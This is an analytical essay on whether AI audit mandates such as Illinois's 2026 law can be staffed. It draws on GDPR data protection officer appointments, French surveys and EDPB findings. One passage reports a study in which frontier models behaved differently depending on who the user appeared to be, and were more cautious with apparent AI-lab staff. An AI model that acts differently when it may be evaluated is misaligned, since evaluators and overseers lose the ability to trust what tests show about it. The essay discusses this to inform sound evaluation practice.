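# Can AI oversight mandates work when qualified evaluators are scarce?

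## What an oversight mandate demands and how a shortage is absorbed

An oversight mandate legally requires an organisation to appoint a specialist to monitor its conduct, or to let an outside specialist check it. Companies that sell shares to the public, for example, must let outside accountants audit their books. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer. American states have begun to place similar duties on the companies that build the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI). All these duties depend on having people who can do the checking, and few people can do it for AI.

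Illinois has gone furthest, with a law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. It requires large AI developers to retain an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, starting in 2028 (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Three weeks after the signing, Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) pointed out in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the law sets up no licence, certificate, register or disciplinary board for these auditors. They wrote that the statute "describes a profession that does not exist". The two co-founded an AI assurance company and would gain if such a profession grew, but their question about who will do the audits is fair and applies well beyond Illinois.

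### Officer, auditor, evaluator

Laws of this kind create three different jobs, and a shortage in one need not mean a shortage in the others.

An officer works for the organisation, usually on its payroll, and advises and monitors it all year round. The data protection officer is the best-known example. The job takes knowledge of the law and of how the organisation runs, such as which department holds which data. The GDPR requires expert knowledge of data protection law and practice. The officer also needs independence from the employer, so the GDPR forbids the employer to instruct the officer on how to carry out the tasks or to dismiss the officer for performing them. Illinois has no close equivalent. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version from before the signing, mentions only "senior personnel" whom the developer puts in charge of implementing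 its safety measures, which is a different job from monitoring them.

An auditor is an outsider who compares what an organisation does with a rule, a standard or the organisation's own promises. Auditors must know how to gather evidence, test internal controls and document a conclusion so that someone else could retrace it. They also need to know the subject well enough to notice when the paperwork doesn't match what the organisation does. The Illinois bill requires "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models (the most capable ones), so an audit firm could hire that expertise. To keep auditors independent, the bill bars any arrangement in which the developer or the auditor has a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the fee may not depend on the result.

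An evaluator tests the AI model itself or judges how much risk it poses, such as whether it could help someone build a weapon or whether it misbehaves when nothing indicates that it is being watched. These experiments are easy to get wrong. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, found in August 2026 that frontier models behaved slightly differently depending on who the user appeared to be, and were more cautious with users who appeared to work at AI labs. An evaluator who doesn't know about such effects may mistake a model's response to the test conditions for its usual behavior.

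Evaluators must be independent of the developer but depend on it for access. In its open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than a hundred signatories, the AI Evaluator Forum asks that no frontier AI company own or govern an evaluating organisation or do other significant business with it, and that evaluators refuse any reward tied to their findings. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objected that the employment check in the Forum's longer independence standard misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard can't deal with an evaluator's hope of being invited back.

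Better access can make it harder for evaluators to stay independent. Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests on a finished model come too late, because some of the worst risks arise while the developer is still using the model internally, and that evaluators need the same access as employees. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who told Krywko he had audited around 30 AI companies, worries that outsiders who get a badge and a desk and go to the Friday drinks will find it difficult to criticise people who have become almost friends.

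The boundaries between these jobs are not fixed. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use "audit" for a combined exercise that verifies a company's claims and also evaluates its systems. But the distinction matters a good deal when counting people because, as Malackowski and Malackowski observe, large accounting firms know how to check an organisation against a stated framework but have yet to add frontier-model expertise to their methods, while specialised evaluation labs have the technical depth but don't do compliance audits. They add that many labs have research relationships with developers and that Illinois forbids this. The second claim seems too strong, since the bill refers to a financial interest, and an unpaid research collaboration would not obviously be one.

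### Why supply lags behind the law

A legislature can create demand for auditors on a date it chooses, but it can't ensure that enough qualified auditors exist by then. Before a new kind of auditor can start work, somebody has to write the standard, build a course around it and find people to take it. The graduates then need practice, ideally under an experienced auditor, but a new field has few of them. Accreditation, the formal recognition that a person or body is competent, comes last, because an accrediting authority needs a standard to judge against.

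Illinois allows just under 18 months between the governor's signature and the start of the audit duty. The shortage of evaluators predates the law. In *Ecosystem Requirements* (2024), NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, warned that the supply of capable evaluators was already lagging behind the technology. It also cited one AI company's remark that most of the talent is inside private AI labs. In November 2026, Irwin's *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* similarly found that too few people had the right skills to staff a demanding regime, and that training more might take longer than many expect.

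Opponents of the Illinois law made this their main argument. The trade association NetChoice (2026) testified that no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods existed for such audits. It asked legislators to drop the requirement, or at least to commission a study and delay the requirement until these were in place. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls the argument weak because the 2028 start gives developers, regulators and auditors enough time to prepare.

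NetChoice had a point about the missing standards, but if lawmakers wait for the profession to appear before they impose a duty, they may wait a long time, because people train for work they expect to find. NTIA noted that market demand could show motivated students that AI assurance is a viable career, and a legal duty with a set date is a strong signal of demand. The NYU center's confidence in 18 months looks justified for experienced security auditors and machine-learning researchers, who would need only to change jobs and learn what they are missing. It is probably not enough time to take a beginner through a course that nobody has yet designed. Whether enough evaluators will be ready therefore depends mostly on how many experienced people are willing to move and have no ties to the developers.

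### Measuring the gap

Whether a workforce is large enough depends, Brundage and colleagues note, on the number of clients and audits, the breadth and depth of each audit, and the number of qualified personnel. These quantities fit into a single ratio, coverage:

> coverage = (qualified people × usable hours per person) ÷ (required checks × hours per check)

The top line is the expert time available in a year, and the bottom line is the expert time needed to comply with the law. "Usable" hours are those left for checking after holidays, administration, training and other clients. "Hours per check" is how long a proper check takes, regardless of how long people actually spend on it.

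Suppose a law requires a yearly check of 40 companies, and a proper check takes 600 expert hours per company, for a total of 24,000 hours. Twelve people are qualified, and each has 1,000 usable hours a year, for a total of 12,000. Coverage is 0.5, so there is time to do half the work properly.

Independence rules lower coverage further. Many experts on frontier AI hold shares in the companies that make it, and Brundage and colleagues warn that excluding all of them could leave the pool too small. If the law excludes three of the twelve for holding such shares, 9,000 hours remain and coverage falls to 0.375.

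An average can also conceal a bottleneck, because when skills can't substitute for one another, the scarcest one limits how many checks can be completed. Chiodo argues that an audit team must mirror the development team role for role, because a role with no counterpart on the audit team goes unaudited. Suppose each of the 40 checks requires 100 hours from a specialist in biological weapons, and only one of the twelve people is such a specialist. The checks would require 4,000 specialist hours, but only 1,000 are available. Hiring a dozen more generalists would raise overall coverage to about one, but still only ten companies could get a complete check.

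The amount of evaluation work a mandate requires is partly a political choice. Illinois calls for one compliance audit per developer per year. Irwin describes a pending Massachusetts bill that would add independent evaluations of catastrophic risk roughly every four months, which would multiply the work without adding anyone to do it. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the higher levels, auditors take less on trust and spend more time verifying, so a workforce large enough for light checks might be far too small for thorough ones. They also want funders to pay for regular public estimates of audit capacity so that mandates can take account of it, and they caution that "asking the impossible" encourages corner-cutting.

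### Five ways to absorb a shortfall

When the deadline arrives and coverage is 0.5, something has to give. There are five possibilities, and they leave different traces.

A shortage can push up pay and lead more people to retrain as evaluators, which is what lawmakers hope for. In the data, salaries would rise relative to those in neighbouring occupations, and the number of qualified people would rise after a delay. If salaries rise and the headcount doesn't, employers are only bidding against each other for the same few experts. In AI, the obvious recruits work for the developers, so hiring them raises the question of independence again. Brundage and colleagues would rather recruit from universities, whose researchers already have many of the technical skills and could use the extra income.

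Alternatively, the standard for "qualified" drops. Employers accept a short course where they once wanted years of practice, or a regulator interprets "competence" loosely. One could detect this by comparing the credentials and experience of people who took up posts before and after the deadline, and by checking the requirements in job advertisements. Standards for independence can fall too. Brundage and colleagues themselves suggest that, where a long cooling-off period would be too restrictive, recent employees of AI companies might join an audit as subcontractors with narrowly limited roles. NTIA called this a dilemma, since lower standards may increase the supply of auditors but make audits less effective. But it observed that overly strict credential requirements can exclude capable people, so a fall in formal qualifications doesn't prove a fall in quality. A better test is to have a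 second auditor, with the same access, repeat the work and see whether the findings match.

In a shortage, the same number of evaluators can also take on more work while the standards stay the same. The twelve experts cover all 40 companies at 300 hours per company, and every company gets a report. The signs are the number of clients per person, the hours logged per check and, for officers inside organisations, the share who hold the post on top of another job. Passages repeated word for word in reports on different clients are another sign. This is perhaps the easiest of the five outcomes to miss, because the file is complete.

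Lawmakers may postpone the duty or waive it for some companies. Either choice leaves a public record in amended start dates, raised thresholds or lists of exemptions. The Daily Herald reported that Illinois legislators moved their bill's effective date from 2027 to 2028 while the bill was still under consideration. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a company that signs up may skip the independent external evaluation if it cannot appoint a suitably qualified evaluator, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, so a shortage can itself remove the duty. Postponing or waiving the duty has one advantage over stretching. If the invented law exempted 20 of its 40 companies, the other 20 could have a proper check, and everyone would know which companies had gone without one.

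Finally, organisations may ignore the duty. Measuring this requires knowing how many organisations owe the duty and how many have met it, and the first number is often harder to get. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and the Illinois bill requires them to publish a summary and a redacted copy of each audit, so a missing audit would be easy to notice. But when a law covers every organisation that handles a certain kind of data, the regulator may have no list of them. Surveys and fines then give partial evidence, and a low number of fines may mean either that organisations are complying or that the regulator isn't checking.

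Most shortages will produce some mixture of these, and the mixture depends a good deal on what the regulator checks. If officials check only that there is a name on the register and a report in the file, a lower bar or a heavier caseload will satisfy them as well as a trained newcomer would, and will cost the organisation less. A count of filled posts, usually the first statistic to appear after a mandate takes effect, is therefore of little use without figures on pay, qualifications and workload.

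## How the data protection officer posts were filled

The data protection officer (DPO) is a good test case because the European Union imposed the duty to appoint one in every member state on the same day, May 25, 2018, and national regulators have registered the appointments ever since. France also has figures on qualifications and workload, which the registers lack. Its labour ministry and its data protection authority, the CNIL, have surveyed the country's DPOs five times, most recently in November 2025, asking what work they had done before and how much time they gave to the post.

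### What the law asks for

Articles 37 to 39 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) define the role of the data protection officer (DPO). A public authority must appoint a DPO whatever data it holds, except for courts acting in their judicial capacity. A company must appoint one if its core activities involve regular and systematic monitoring of people on a large scale, or large-scale processing of sensitive data such as health records. Member states may require more organisations to appoint a DPO, and Germany has done so.

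The law sets no numerical threshold for "large scale". The Article 29 Working Party, a group of Europe's data protection regulators, wrote in its *Guidelines on Data Protection Officers ('DPOs')* (2016) that no single number would suit every case, and gave examples instead. A hospital processes patient data on a large scale and a doctor practising alone does not, but the regulators acknowledged a "large grey zone" between these extremes. They advised organisations to record their reasons for deciding that they didn't need a DPO, and encouraged organisations that weren't required to have one to appoint one anyway. A voluntary DPO has the same legal protections and tasks as a compulsory one, so a company that wants only an informal privacy adviser has to give that person another title. Because the threshold is vague and organisations can appoint a DPO voluntarily, the number of posts was hard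 to predict, and nobody can say precisely how many organisations should have a DPO and don't.

The competence requirement is just as loose. The law requires "expert knowledge" but specifies no degree, examination or minimum experience. A recital, one of the explanatory notes before the articles, makes the level of knowledge depend on the kind of data processing the organisation does. Financier Worldwide's *New DPO guidelines adopted by EU body* pointed out that the regulators' guidelines did not address how hard it is to find a suitable person.

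Data protection officers (DPOs) have a large job on paper. Their advising and monitoring work includes staff training, audits and formal assessments of risky data projects, and they also deal with the regulator. The employer must supply the necessary resources and let the DPO report to the highest level of management.

The same articles, however, let an organisation fill the post without hiring anyone. A corporate group may share one DPO among all its companies, as long as each site can reach that person easily, and several public bodies may do the same. The DPO may also be an outside contractor, or an employee who has another job in the organisation, provided the two roles don't conflict. According to Mondaq's *DPOs can wear many hats but not all*, the EU's Court of Justice later ruled in the X-FAB case that the other job must not involve deciding why or how the organisation processes personal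 data. That presumably excludes a marketing director who chooses what customer data to collect, but it allows many other office jobs.

### Forecast and outcome

The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), a professional body that also sells training and certificates, estimated in 2016 that the new law would require at least 28,000 DPOs.

The estimate began with companies of more than 250 employees, leaving out smaller ones to be conservative. It assumed that every company with 5,000 or more staff would need a DPO because of its employee data alone. It also counted up to half of the large companies in data-heavy trades such as airlines, hotels and accountancy, and all of those in information and communication. That gave 11,790 companies. Adding 7,226 financial institutions, 535 life insurers and most of the 4,500 American firms in a transatlantic data-transfer scheme brought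 the private sector to about 24,000. For the public sector, it assumed that 19 million public administration employees worked in agencies of 1,000, which gave 19,000 agencies. It then assumed that five agencies would share each DPO and rounded up to 4,000.

Later that year, Pfeifle and Heimes extended the forecast to the rest of the world in *Study*. They raised the American figure to 9,000 and, as a rule of thumb, assumed that other countries would need DPOs in proportion to their trade with Europe. The United States accounted for 17.1% of Europe's external trade, so all of Europe's trading partners together would need about 52,600 DPOs. Adding the roughly 23,500 posts inside the EU brings the total close to the 75,000 they announced.

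Both forecasts were far too low. Fennessy (2019), in *Study*, collected figures from the regulators of 12 countries and found at least 376,306 registrations before the law's first anniversary. The IAPP then estimated that 500,000 organisations in total had a registered DPO, assuming that the remaining countries had the same ratio of registrations to businesses and counting Germany separately because of its wider duty. IAPP (2019) acknowledged that its forecast of 75,000 had been a significant underestimate. IAPP's *GDPR at Five* (2023) reported more than 700,000 registrations by May 2023.

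Leaving out small companies was probably the biggest mistake. AFCDP's *La dernière étude du ministère du Travail réalisée par l'AFPA* (2024), the French DPO association's summary of the country's fourth DPO survey, reports that 57% of in-house DPOs worked in organisations with fewer than 250 staff. Voluntary appointments also contributed. In the 2020 survey, only 70% of French DPOs said their organisation was obliged to have a DPO.

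Registrations count organisations, though, and the forecasts were meant to count people. Fennessy reports that in France almost 52,000 organisations had registered a DPO but just under 18,000 people held the posts, or about 2.9 organisations per person. If the same ratio held across Europe, the 500,000 organisations of 2019 would have had about 170,000 DPOs, and the 700,000 of 2023 about 240,000. These are rough guesses, because Germany supplied about 40% of the 2019 total and its DPOs may each serve more or fewer organisations than French ones. Even so, 170,000 is six times the original forecast.

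Most of the companies Pfeifle and Heimes surveyed planned to fill the post from their existing staff. Four in ten intended to give the title to whoever already ran their privacy work, and another half intended to choose someone from that person's team or train an existing employee. Fewer than one in ten expected to recruit from outside or hire a firm. The respondents were all already in contact with the IAPP, so their companies were more likely than most to have a privacy team. In an organisation without one, an existing employee given the post would have been doing a job other than privacy.

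### Who took the posts in France

A 2004 law had allowed French organisations to appoint a CIL, a voluntary forerunner of the DPO. But DGEFP's *Mettre en œuvre le règlement général sur la protection des données* (2019), the labour ministry's first survey, found that 71% of DPOs had never been a CIL, and about half had two years' experience of data protection or less. In the same survey, 65.5% of respondents said they had failed to recruit capable help.

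The Ministère du Travail repeated the survey in spring 2020 and published the results in *Délégué à la protection des données (DPO)* (2020). Afpa, the state training agency that runs the surveys, reported on the autumn 2021 round in *Évolution de la fonction de Délégué à la Protection des Données* (2022). CNIL's *Les DPO à l'heure de l'IA* followed the 2024 round and reports answers from November 2025. Together they give the following series.

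| Survey | DPOs registered | Answers | Background in neither law nor IT | Five or more years of higher education | Part-time as DPO | A quarter of their time or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, DGEFP | 21,000 | 1,265 | 34% | 68% | 68% | 28% |
| 2020, Ministère du Travail | over 21,000 | 1,660 | 44% | – | 74% | 43% |
| 2021, Afpa | 28,810 | 1,811 | 47% | 62% | 78% | 55% |
| 2024, AFCDP | 34,440 | 3,625 | 51% | 60% | 85% | – |
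| 2025, CNIL | 38,000 | 2,390 | 54% | 58% | 85% | 60% |

The last two columns leave out external contractors in 2021 and 2025, when they made up 14% and 11% of respondents. "Part-time" here nearly always means the person has another job in the same organisation.

In 2019 the typical French DPO was a lawyer or an IT specialist. By 2024 more than half came from other fields, such as administration, finance and quality control. Applying the survey shares to the register suggests that the number of DPOs with a background in law or IT rose from roughly 14,000 in 2019 to 17,500 in 2025, while the number from other fields rose from about 7,000 to 20,500. On these figures, people from outside law and IT account for nearly four-fifths of the growth.

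They also gave the work less time. The average DPO spent about 56% of a working week on the role in 2019 and 47% a year later, based on the midpoint of each band in the ministry's figures. The number of full-time DPOs employed inside organisations seems to have hardly changed between 2019 and 2025, while the register nearly doubled. The same method gives between 5,000 and 5,800 for 2019, depending on whether the IAPP's or the CNIL's count of DPOs is used, and about 5,100 for 2025.

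DPOs spent more time on the role in the GDPR's early years than their predecessors had, and the decline came later. In a 2015 CNIL survey, 58% of the old CILs gave the role less than two days a month. By 2019, more than half of DPOs gave it at least half their time, so the mandate seems at first to have turned a minor duty into a substantial job at the organisations that moved early. The average time spent on the role then fell as smaller organisations joined the register. In 2021, 44% of the DPOs who spent a quarter of their time or less on the role worked for employers with fewer than 50 staff, compared with 8% of those who spent at least 70% of their time on it.

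Many of the newcomers had not sought the job. A third of the DPOs who spent little time on the role told Afpa in 2021 that their employer had simply designated them, compared with 15% of those who spent most of their time on it. The newcomers were also less senior. The share of in-house DPOs with managerial rank fell from 85% in 2019 to 69% in 2021, partly because more clerical employees and heads of small firms were taking the post.

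In 2019, nearly eight in ten external data protection officers served ten organisations or fewer, but about 5% served more than a hundred. Someone who works 1,600 hours a year for a hundred clients can give each an average of 16 hours, unless colleagues help.

### How far to trust the surveys

Between 6% and 11% of registered DPOs answered each round of the survey. The CNIL gives a 2% margin of error for 2025, but that assumes a random sample, and these respondents chose whether to answer. The bias could run either way. Busy full-time officers may not have time for questionnaires, but I expect people who hold the title in name only to be more underrepresented, because they have little reason to open an email from the regulator. If so, the surveys make French DPOs look more experienced and more committed than they are.

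The survey rounds also differ in ways that make the trend less certain. The CNIL describes its 2025 respondents as very similar to those of 2024, yet 41% of the in-house DPOs worked in organisations with fewer than 250 staff, down from 57%. If the 2025 sample under-represented small employers, the true part-time share that year was probably above 85%. The initial number of DPOs is also uncertain. The ministry's 2020 report gives 11,000 for April 2019, which fits neither the IAPP's 18,000 nor the CNIL's 21,000. Because each round included whoever responded, the series cannot show whether individual DPOs cut their hours or newcomers with fewer hours pulled the average down.

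### Training and certificates

Most of the newcomers had very little training for the role, which made their change of background matter more. In 2021 a third of French DPOs had taken no data protection course since 2016, up seven percentage points in two years. Of those who had taken one, 70% had spent between one and five days on it. By 2024, according to the CNIL, 55% had received no more than two days of training over the previous eight years. In the 2019 report the AFCDP asked whether anyone would accept an operation from a surgeon with three days' training. The association isn't neutral, because it has helped to set up longer courses, but 44% of DPOs told Afpa in 2021 that they needed a complete course.

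The AFCDP did not think DPOs had to be lawyers. It criticised job advertisements that asked only for candidates with legal backgrounds and argued that the mixed backgrounds of the old CILs had been a strength. Someone from quality control may well know better than a lawyer how an organisation runs. Still, 44% of in-house DPOs from other fields reported difficulty mastering the GDPR in 2021, against 23% of those from law and IT.

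Certification could have set a minimum standard, but it is voluntary. The CNIL approves organisations that certify DPOs against its own list of skills. In 2019, almost two-thirds of DPOs were considering some kind of certificate. According to the training company ORSYS, one French data protection exam gives candidates three hours to answer 100 questions. To pass, they need 75% overall and at least half marks in each of three subject areas. An exam like this can test whether someone knows the rules, but it is a poor test of whether they can persuade a sales department to follow them.

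At most a small share of DPOs held the IAPP's European certificate in 2023. The IAPP had issued more than 17,000 by then, and there were over 700,000 DPO registrations. Even if Europe had only 240,000 DPOs and every certificate belonged to one of them, about 7% would have held it. Other certificates exist, so this figure doesn't show how many DPOs were qualified.

### Germany's head start

Germany had required companies to appoint DPOs for decades before the GDPR, and its requirement is still broader than the GDPR's. *Designation of the Data Protection Officer* explains that a company must normally appoint a DPO once 20 people are constantly engaged in automated data processing. Many ordinary offices meet that threshold, which helps explain why Germany had close to 200,000 organisations with a registered DPO in 2019, almost four times as many as France.

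The German total shows that a country can sustain a very large number of appointments, but not how well trained the appointees are or how many hours they work. In Belgium, by contrast, the role was entirely new, and the AFCDP's local group was still planning a survey in 2019. So the available figures don't show whether an early start produces better DPOs.

In France, 36% of the DPOs who had previously been CILs registered before the May 2018 deadline, compared with 24% of those who had not. Experience helped, but most of the former CILs still registered on or after the day the duty took effect, even though the law had given two years' notice.

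German politicians have since moved to reduce the demand for DPOs. On December 4, 2025, the Chancellor and the heads of the state governments decided to abolish the national duty for companies to appoint one and rely on Article 37 alone. BvD's *Die Rolle der Datenschutzbeauftragten (DSB) stärken* (2025) objected that companies would keep all their other data protection duties and that managers would have to buy legal advice instead. The BvD represents DPOs, whose jobs are at stake, but it is right that the other duties would remain.

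### Understaffing since 2025

Seven years after the deadline, employers still reported staff shortages. ITPro's *Data privacy professionals are severely underfunded* describes a 2025 survey by ISACA, an association for IT audit and security professionals, that found half of Europe's technical privacy teams were understaffed, about the same as the year before. A third had trouble keeping qualified people, and nearly half of organisations were training staff from other fields to fill privacy roles.

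These teams build privacy protections into computer systems, so they overlap only partly with DPOs. A team can also be understaffed because its employer won't pay for another post, even when candidates are available. More than half of the respondents expected their budgets to shrink that year. In France, 77% of DPOs worked without a team in 2025 and 66% had no budget.

Meanwhile, the job is expanding to cover AI. Among French DPOs whose organisations used or planned to use AI, 55% were already responsible for compliance with the EU's AI Act. Only 27% said they knew the Act well, and 85% of all DPOs had taken no course on AI.

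### Which response did most of the work

Of the five ways to absorb a shortfall, stretching absorbed the most, at least in France. In 2019, 18,000 people served as DPOs for 52,000 organisations, so sharing covered 34,000 more organisations than one-to-one appointments would have. After that, the register grew mainly through people who added the post to another job, while the number of full-time DPOs stayed about the same.

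Lower standards were the second factor, and probably became more important over time. Officers' formal education and seniority fell, as did the share of specialists, and training did not make up for the decline. It is hard to say how far standards fell, because the law had never defined the required level.

Supply responded in the sense that 17,000 more people in France held the title of data protection officer (DPO) by 2025. There is less evidence that employers raised pay to attract experts. The IAPP reported an average DPO salary of $88,000 in Europe in 2019, but it had surveyed its own members. In the ministry's 2020 survey, 57% of in-house DPOs earned less than €45,000 a year. These figures don't compare DPO pay with pay in similar occupations over time, so pay for the best-qualified may still have risen.

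Postponement did little to help fill the posts, because the duty to appoint an officer took effect for everyone at once. Some organisations surely ignored the duty, but there is no reliable count of them.

Part-time appointments did not always do harm. A firm with 15 employees and a short customer list may need only a few days of a DPO's time each year, and the GDPR requires DPOs to take account of the risk involved. A part-time DPO may also have help. The ministry gives the example of a legal director who spends a quarter of the week on the role and has five staff to do the rest. But among DPOs who gave the post a quarter of their time or less in 2020, only 16% had a team, and about one in nine worked in an organisation with at least 1,000 employees.

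## How well data protection officers could do the work

Someone who spends one day a week as a DPO can still do the job properly if the employer handles little personal data and takes the DPO's advice seriously. The French surveys mainly covered who held the posts and for how many hours. Twenty-five data protection authorities across Europe investigated the conditions DPOs worked under in 2023. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which these authorities coordinate their work, published the results in *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024).

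### Who answered the questions

The authorities contacted 61,962 recipients, made up of 42,875 organisations and 19,087 DPOs. They received 17,490 completed questionnaires, 15,108 from organisations and only 2,382 from DPOs. Most of the answers therefore came from employers describing their own compliance to a regulator. The EDPB accepts that they may have given a more positive account than their DPOs would have. The average answers differ as one would expect:

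| Answer | Organisations | DPOs |
|---|---|---|
| Management has set out the DPO's tasks in writing | 86.4% | 71.4% |
| A full-time DPO can spend over 90% of working hours on the role | 35.4% | 22.2% |
| The DPO always has enough information | 54.7% | 39.5% |
| The organisation always consults the DPO on data protection issues | 27.9% | 20.8% |
| The organisation follows the DPO's opinions very well | 60.7% | 47.3% |

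The two columns come largely from different countries, because sixteen authorities questioned only organisations, seven questioned only DPOs, and two questioned both. Some of the gap may reflect national differences.

Organisations that weren't complying could also decline to reply. Greece's authority sent its questionnaire to 31 public bodies, and three didn't answer. Two of those three had no DPO, according to the national reports in the EDPB's *Appendix 1.2* (2024). Across Europe, only 12 respondents admitted that they lacked a legally required DPO, and the EDPB thinks it highly unlikely that these were the only cases.

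Answers about compliance were also more favourable where the authority ran a formal investigation than where it sent a mass anonymous survey. The organisations under investigation may have been better run, since they included banks, but they also had more reason to be careful about what they admitted.

Most of the percentages below are medians of the national results, so an authority that processed 10 answers counts as much as one that processed 10,257. The national results are therefore more informative than the European ones where the two differ.

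### Time, money and knowledge

A median of 45.82% of DPOs worked full time, and 33.97% served several organisations. The national share of full-timers ranged from 8.3% to 83.3%, which probably reflects whom each authority contacted as much as how countries staff the role. "Full time" also did not always mean working only as a DPO. When asked how much of their working time a full-time DPO could give to the role, about 40% of DPOs chose half or less. Many of them presumably had a full-time job that included the DPO role.

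In August 2023, Belgium's regulator found that 120 hours a year, or a little over two hours a week, was not enough time for a municipality's external DPO, given the large volume of data the municipality held on a large number of people. An external DPO with a hundred clients can give each of them only about 16 hours a year.

Most respondents nevertheless considered the DPO's resources sufficient. An average of 91% said so where authorities questioned private organisations, compared with 66% where they questioned public bodies. Belgium is a better comparison because one authority asked both sectors the same questions. There, 61.3% of public-sector respondents said resources were insufficient, compared with 33.3% in the private sector. Public-sector DPOs were also less likely to have a deputy or a budget. This matters because people usually can't move their tax or school records to another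 organisation.

The findings on knowledge are harder to interpret. The law requires every DPO to have expert knowledge, yet a median of only 74.97% of respondents said the post required expert knowledge of data protection rules. In Estonia, 12% said the post was compulsory but required no particular expertise in data protection. About half of DPOs had at least six years' experience, and a median of 90.91% of respondents said that the DPO or the DPO's staff had experience or expert knowledge in the field. But that question combined experience with expertise, and as the EDPB points out, experience alone doesn't meet the legal standard.

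An earlier survey of 732 DPOs by Croatia's data protection authority, conducted in 2020 and 2021, found that 54% had no experience of data protection before they took the role. 82% said they needed more education in it.

Training varied widely. A median of 24.7% of respondents reported more than 32 hours a year, the most common answer, and another 9.5% reported 25 to 32 hours. The EDPB concludes that a strong majority received 24 hours or less. That conclusion is a little too strong, because the remainder includes people who didn't know or didn't answer, who made up 10% in Belgium. Still, many DPOs seem to have had no more than three days of training a year to keep up with court rulings, new guidance and several new European laws on data and AI.

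### Advising, monitoring and doing

Nearly all DPOs (a median of 96.51%) gave advice on data protection obligations, but fewer monitored what the organisation then did. The least common of their legal tasks was monitoring data protection impact assessments, in which an organisation works out in advance how a risky use of data could harm people and how to prevent it. A median of 69.66% of respondents said that their DPO did this, and in one country only 31.38% said so. Some of the other organisations may never have needed an assessment, but the authorities didn't ask what kind of data they processed.

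More worryingly, a median of 32.88% said the DPO drafted or carried out these assessments. The GDPR requires the organisation to carry them out and to ask its DPO for advice. The DPO is then supposed to judge whether the organisation did the assessment correctly and whether its conclusions comply with the law, so a DPO who wrote the assessment would be reviewing their own work.

The EDPB says each of these problems leads to the next. An organisation gives its DPO too few resources, the DPO ends up with tasks outside the role, those tasks create a conflict of interest, and the DPO can't monitor properly. For example, in an organisation where only the DPO knows the GDPR, a department might want to buy software that tracks its customers. The purchase needs an impact assessment that nobody else can write, so the DPO writes it. This takes time the DPO could have spent checking other projects and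 leaves nobody independent to review this one.

In focus groups reported in *Changes in Conducting Data Protection Risk Assessment and After GDPR implementation* (2023), one practitioner complained that colleagues think "responsibility for anything data protection related devolves to you". One Estonian DPO told the regulator that they received every task containing the word "data", including IT and information security work.

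But the survey doesn't establish the whole causal chain. The EDPB doesn't report whether the DPOs who lacked resources were the same ones who had conflicting tasks, and the questionnaire didn't ask how large each organisation was. Cause and effect could also be reversed in the first step, with DPOs short of time because their employers had already given them other work. In either case, monitoring is the easiest task to drop, because few people will remind the DPO to inspect them, while colleagues waiting for a contract or an impact assessment will ask for it.

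### X-FAB and conflicts of interest

The leading case on conflicts of interest concerned an employee of X-FAB Dresden, a German company. SCL's *CJEU rules on dismissal of a data protection officer under the GDPR* (2023) recounts that he had worked there since 1993 and chaired its works council, the staff's representative body. In 2015 X-FAB and other companies in its group each also appointed him as their DPO. X-FAB later removed him as DPO, arguing that the two positions conflicted, according to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 9 February 2023, C-453/21, X-FAB*. Germany's Federal Labour Court asked the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) what counts as a conflict.

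The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Sixth Chamber)* (2023) bars a DPO from having other duties that would lead them to decide why and how the organisation uses personal data, because a DPO must review those decisions and can't do so independently after making them. The judgment doesn't list forbidden jobs. A court must assess each case, including the organisation's structure and internal policies.

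The test depends on what a person decides, so senior people fail it more often than junior ones. The law firm Matheson's commentary *Two hats, many clashes?* reports that Irish and multinational businesses regularly give the DPO role to their chief operating officer or chief technology officer. A chief technology officer who chooses a system for storing customer records would then have to judge whether that choice was lawful. In seven of the countries surveyed, more than 20% of respondents said their DPO belonged to the highest level of management, and a median of 17% said the DPO took part in decisions on processing personal data. The heads of small French firms who took the post themselves would presumably also fail the test.

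Outsourcing the DPO role can also create conflicts of interest. Danish municipalities often hire law firms as their DPOs, and some of these firms also advise the municipalities and handle their legal cases. One authority found an external DPO who served both an organisation and the contractor that processed its data, although the organisation had a duty to monitor the contractor.

In April 2020, three years before X-FAB, Belgium's regulator applied a strict standard when it decided that a DPO who was also responsible for a company's audit, risk and compliance departments had a conflict of interest. The decision understandably drew reactions in Belgium and abroad, since an employer without a privacy expert might well look for a DPO in those departments, where people know how to check things. A strict independence rule therefore excludes some of the most capable internal candidates, which makes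 a shortage worse. The regulator was probably still right, because a person who runs three departments makes many decisions about the data those departments use.

The GDPR allows fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules on DPOs. Poland's authority fined one organisation that had failed to involve its DPO in its processing operations and whose DPO had performed the tasks without due regard to the risks. But regulators have seldom examined a DPO's work in this much detail. By 2023, ten of the participating authorities had taken some action to enforce the DPO rules, and much of it concerned failures to appoint a DPO. Portugal fined public bodies that had no DPO, and France ordered 22 municipalities to appoint one. The Dutch authority had cited the DPO's position in several fines but had never issued a decision on that alone. In some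 countries regulators can't fine public bodies, and the Czech authority thinks this has not helped DPOs get resources in Czech ministries.

### Access to information and to management

DPOs depend on other people to keep them informed. A median of 22.54% of respondents said that the organisation always involved or consulted the DPO on data protection issues, and 41.92% said that the DPO always had enough information. The first figure may overstate the problem, because the questionnaire didn't define an "issue" and a DPO doesn't need to see every routine query. A clearer sign of the problem is that one of fourteen Czech ministries said it involved its DPO in fewer than 5% of data protection matters.

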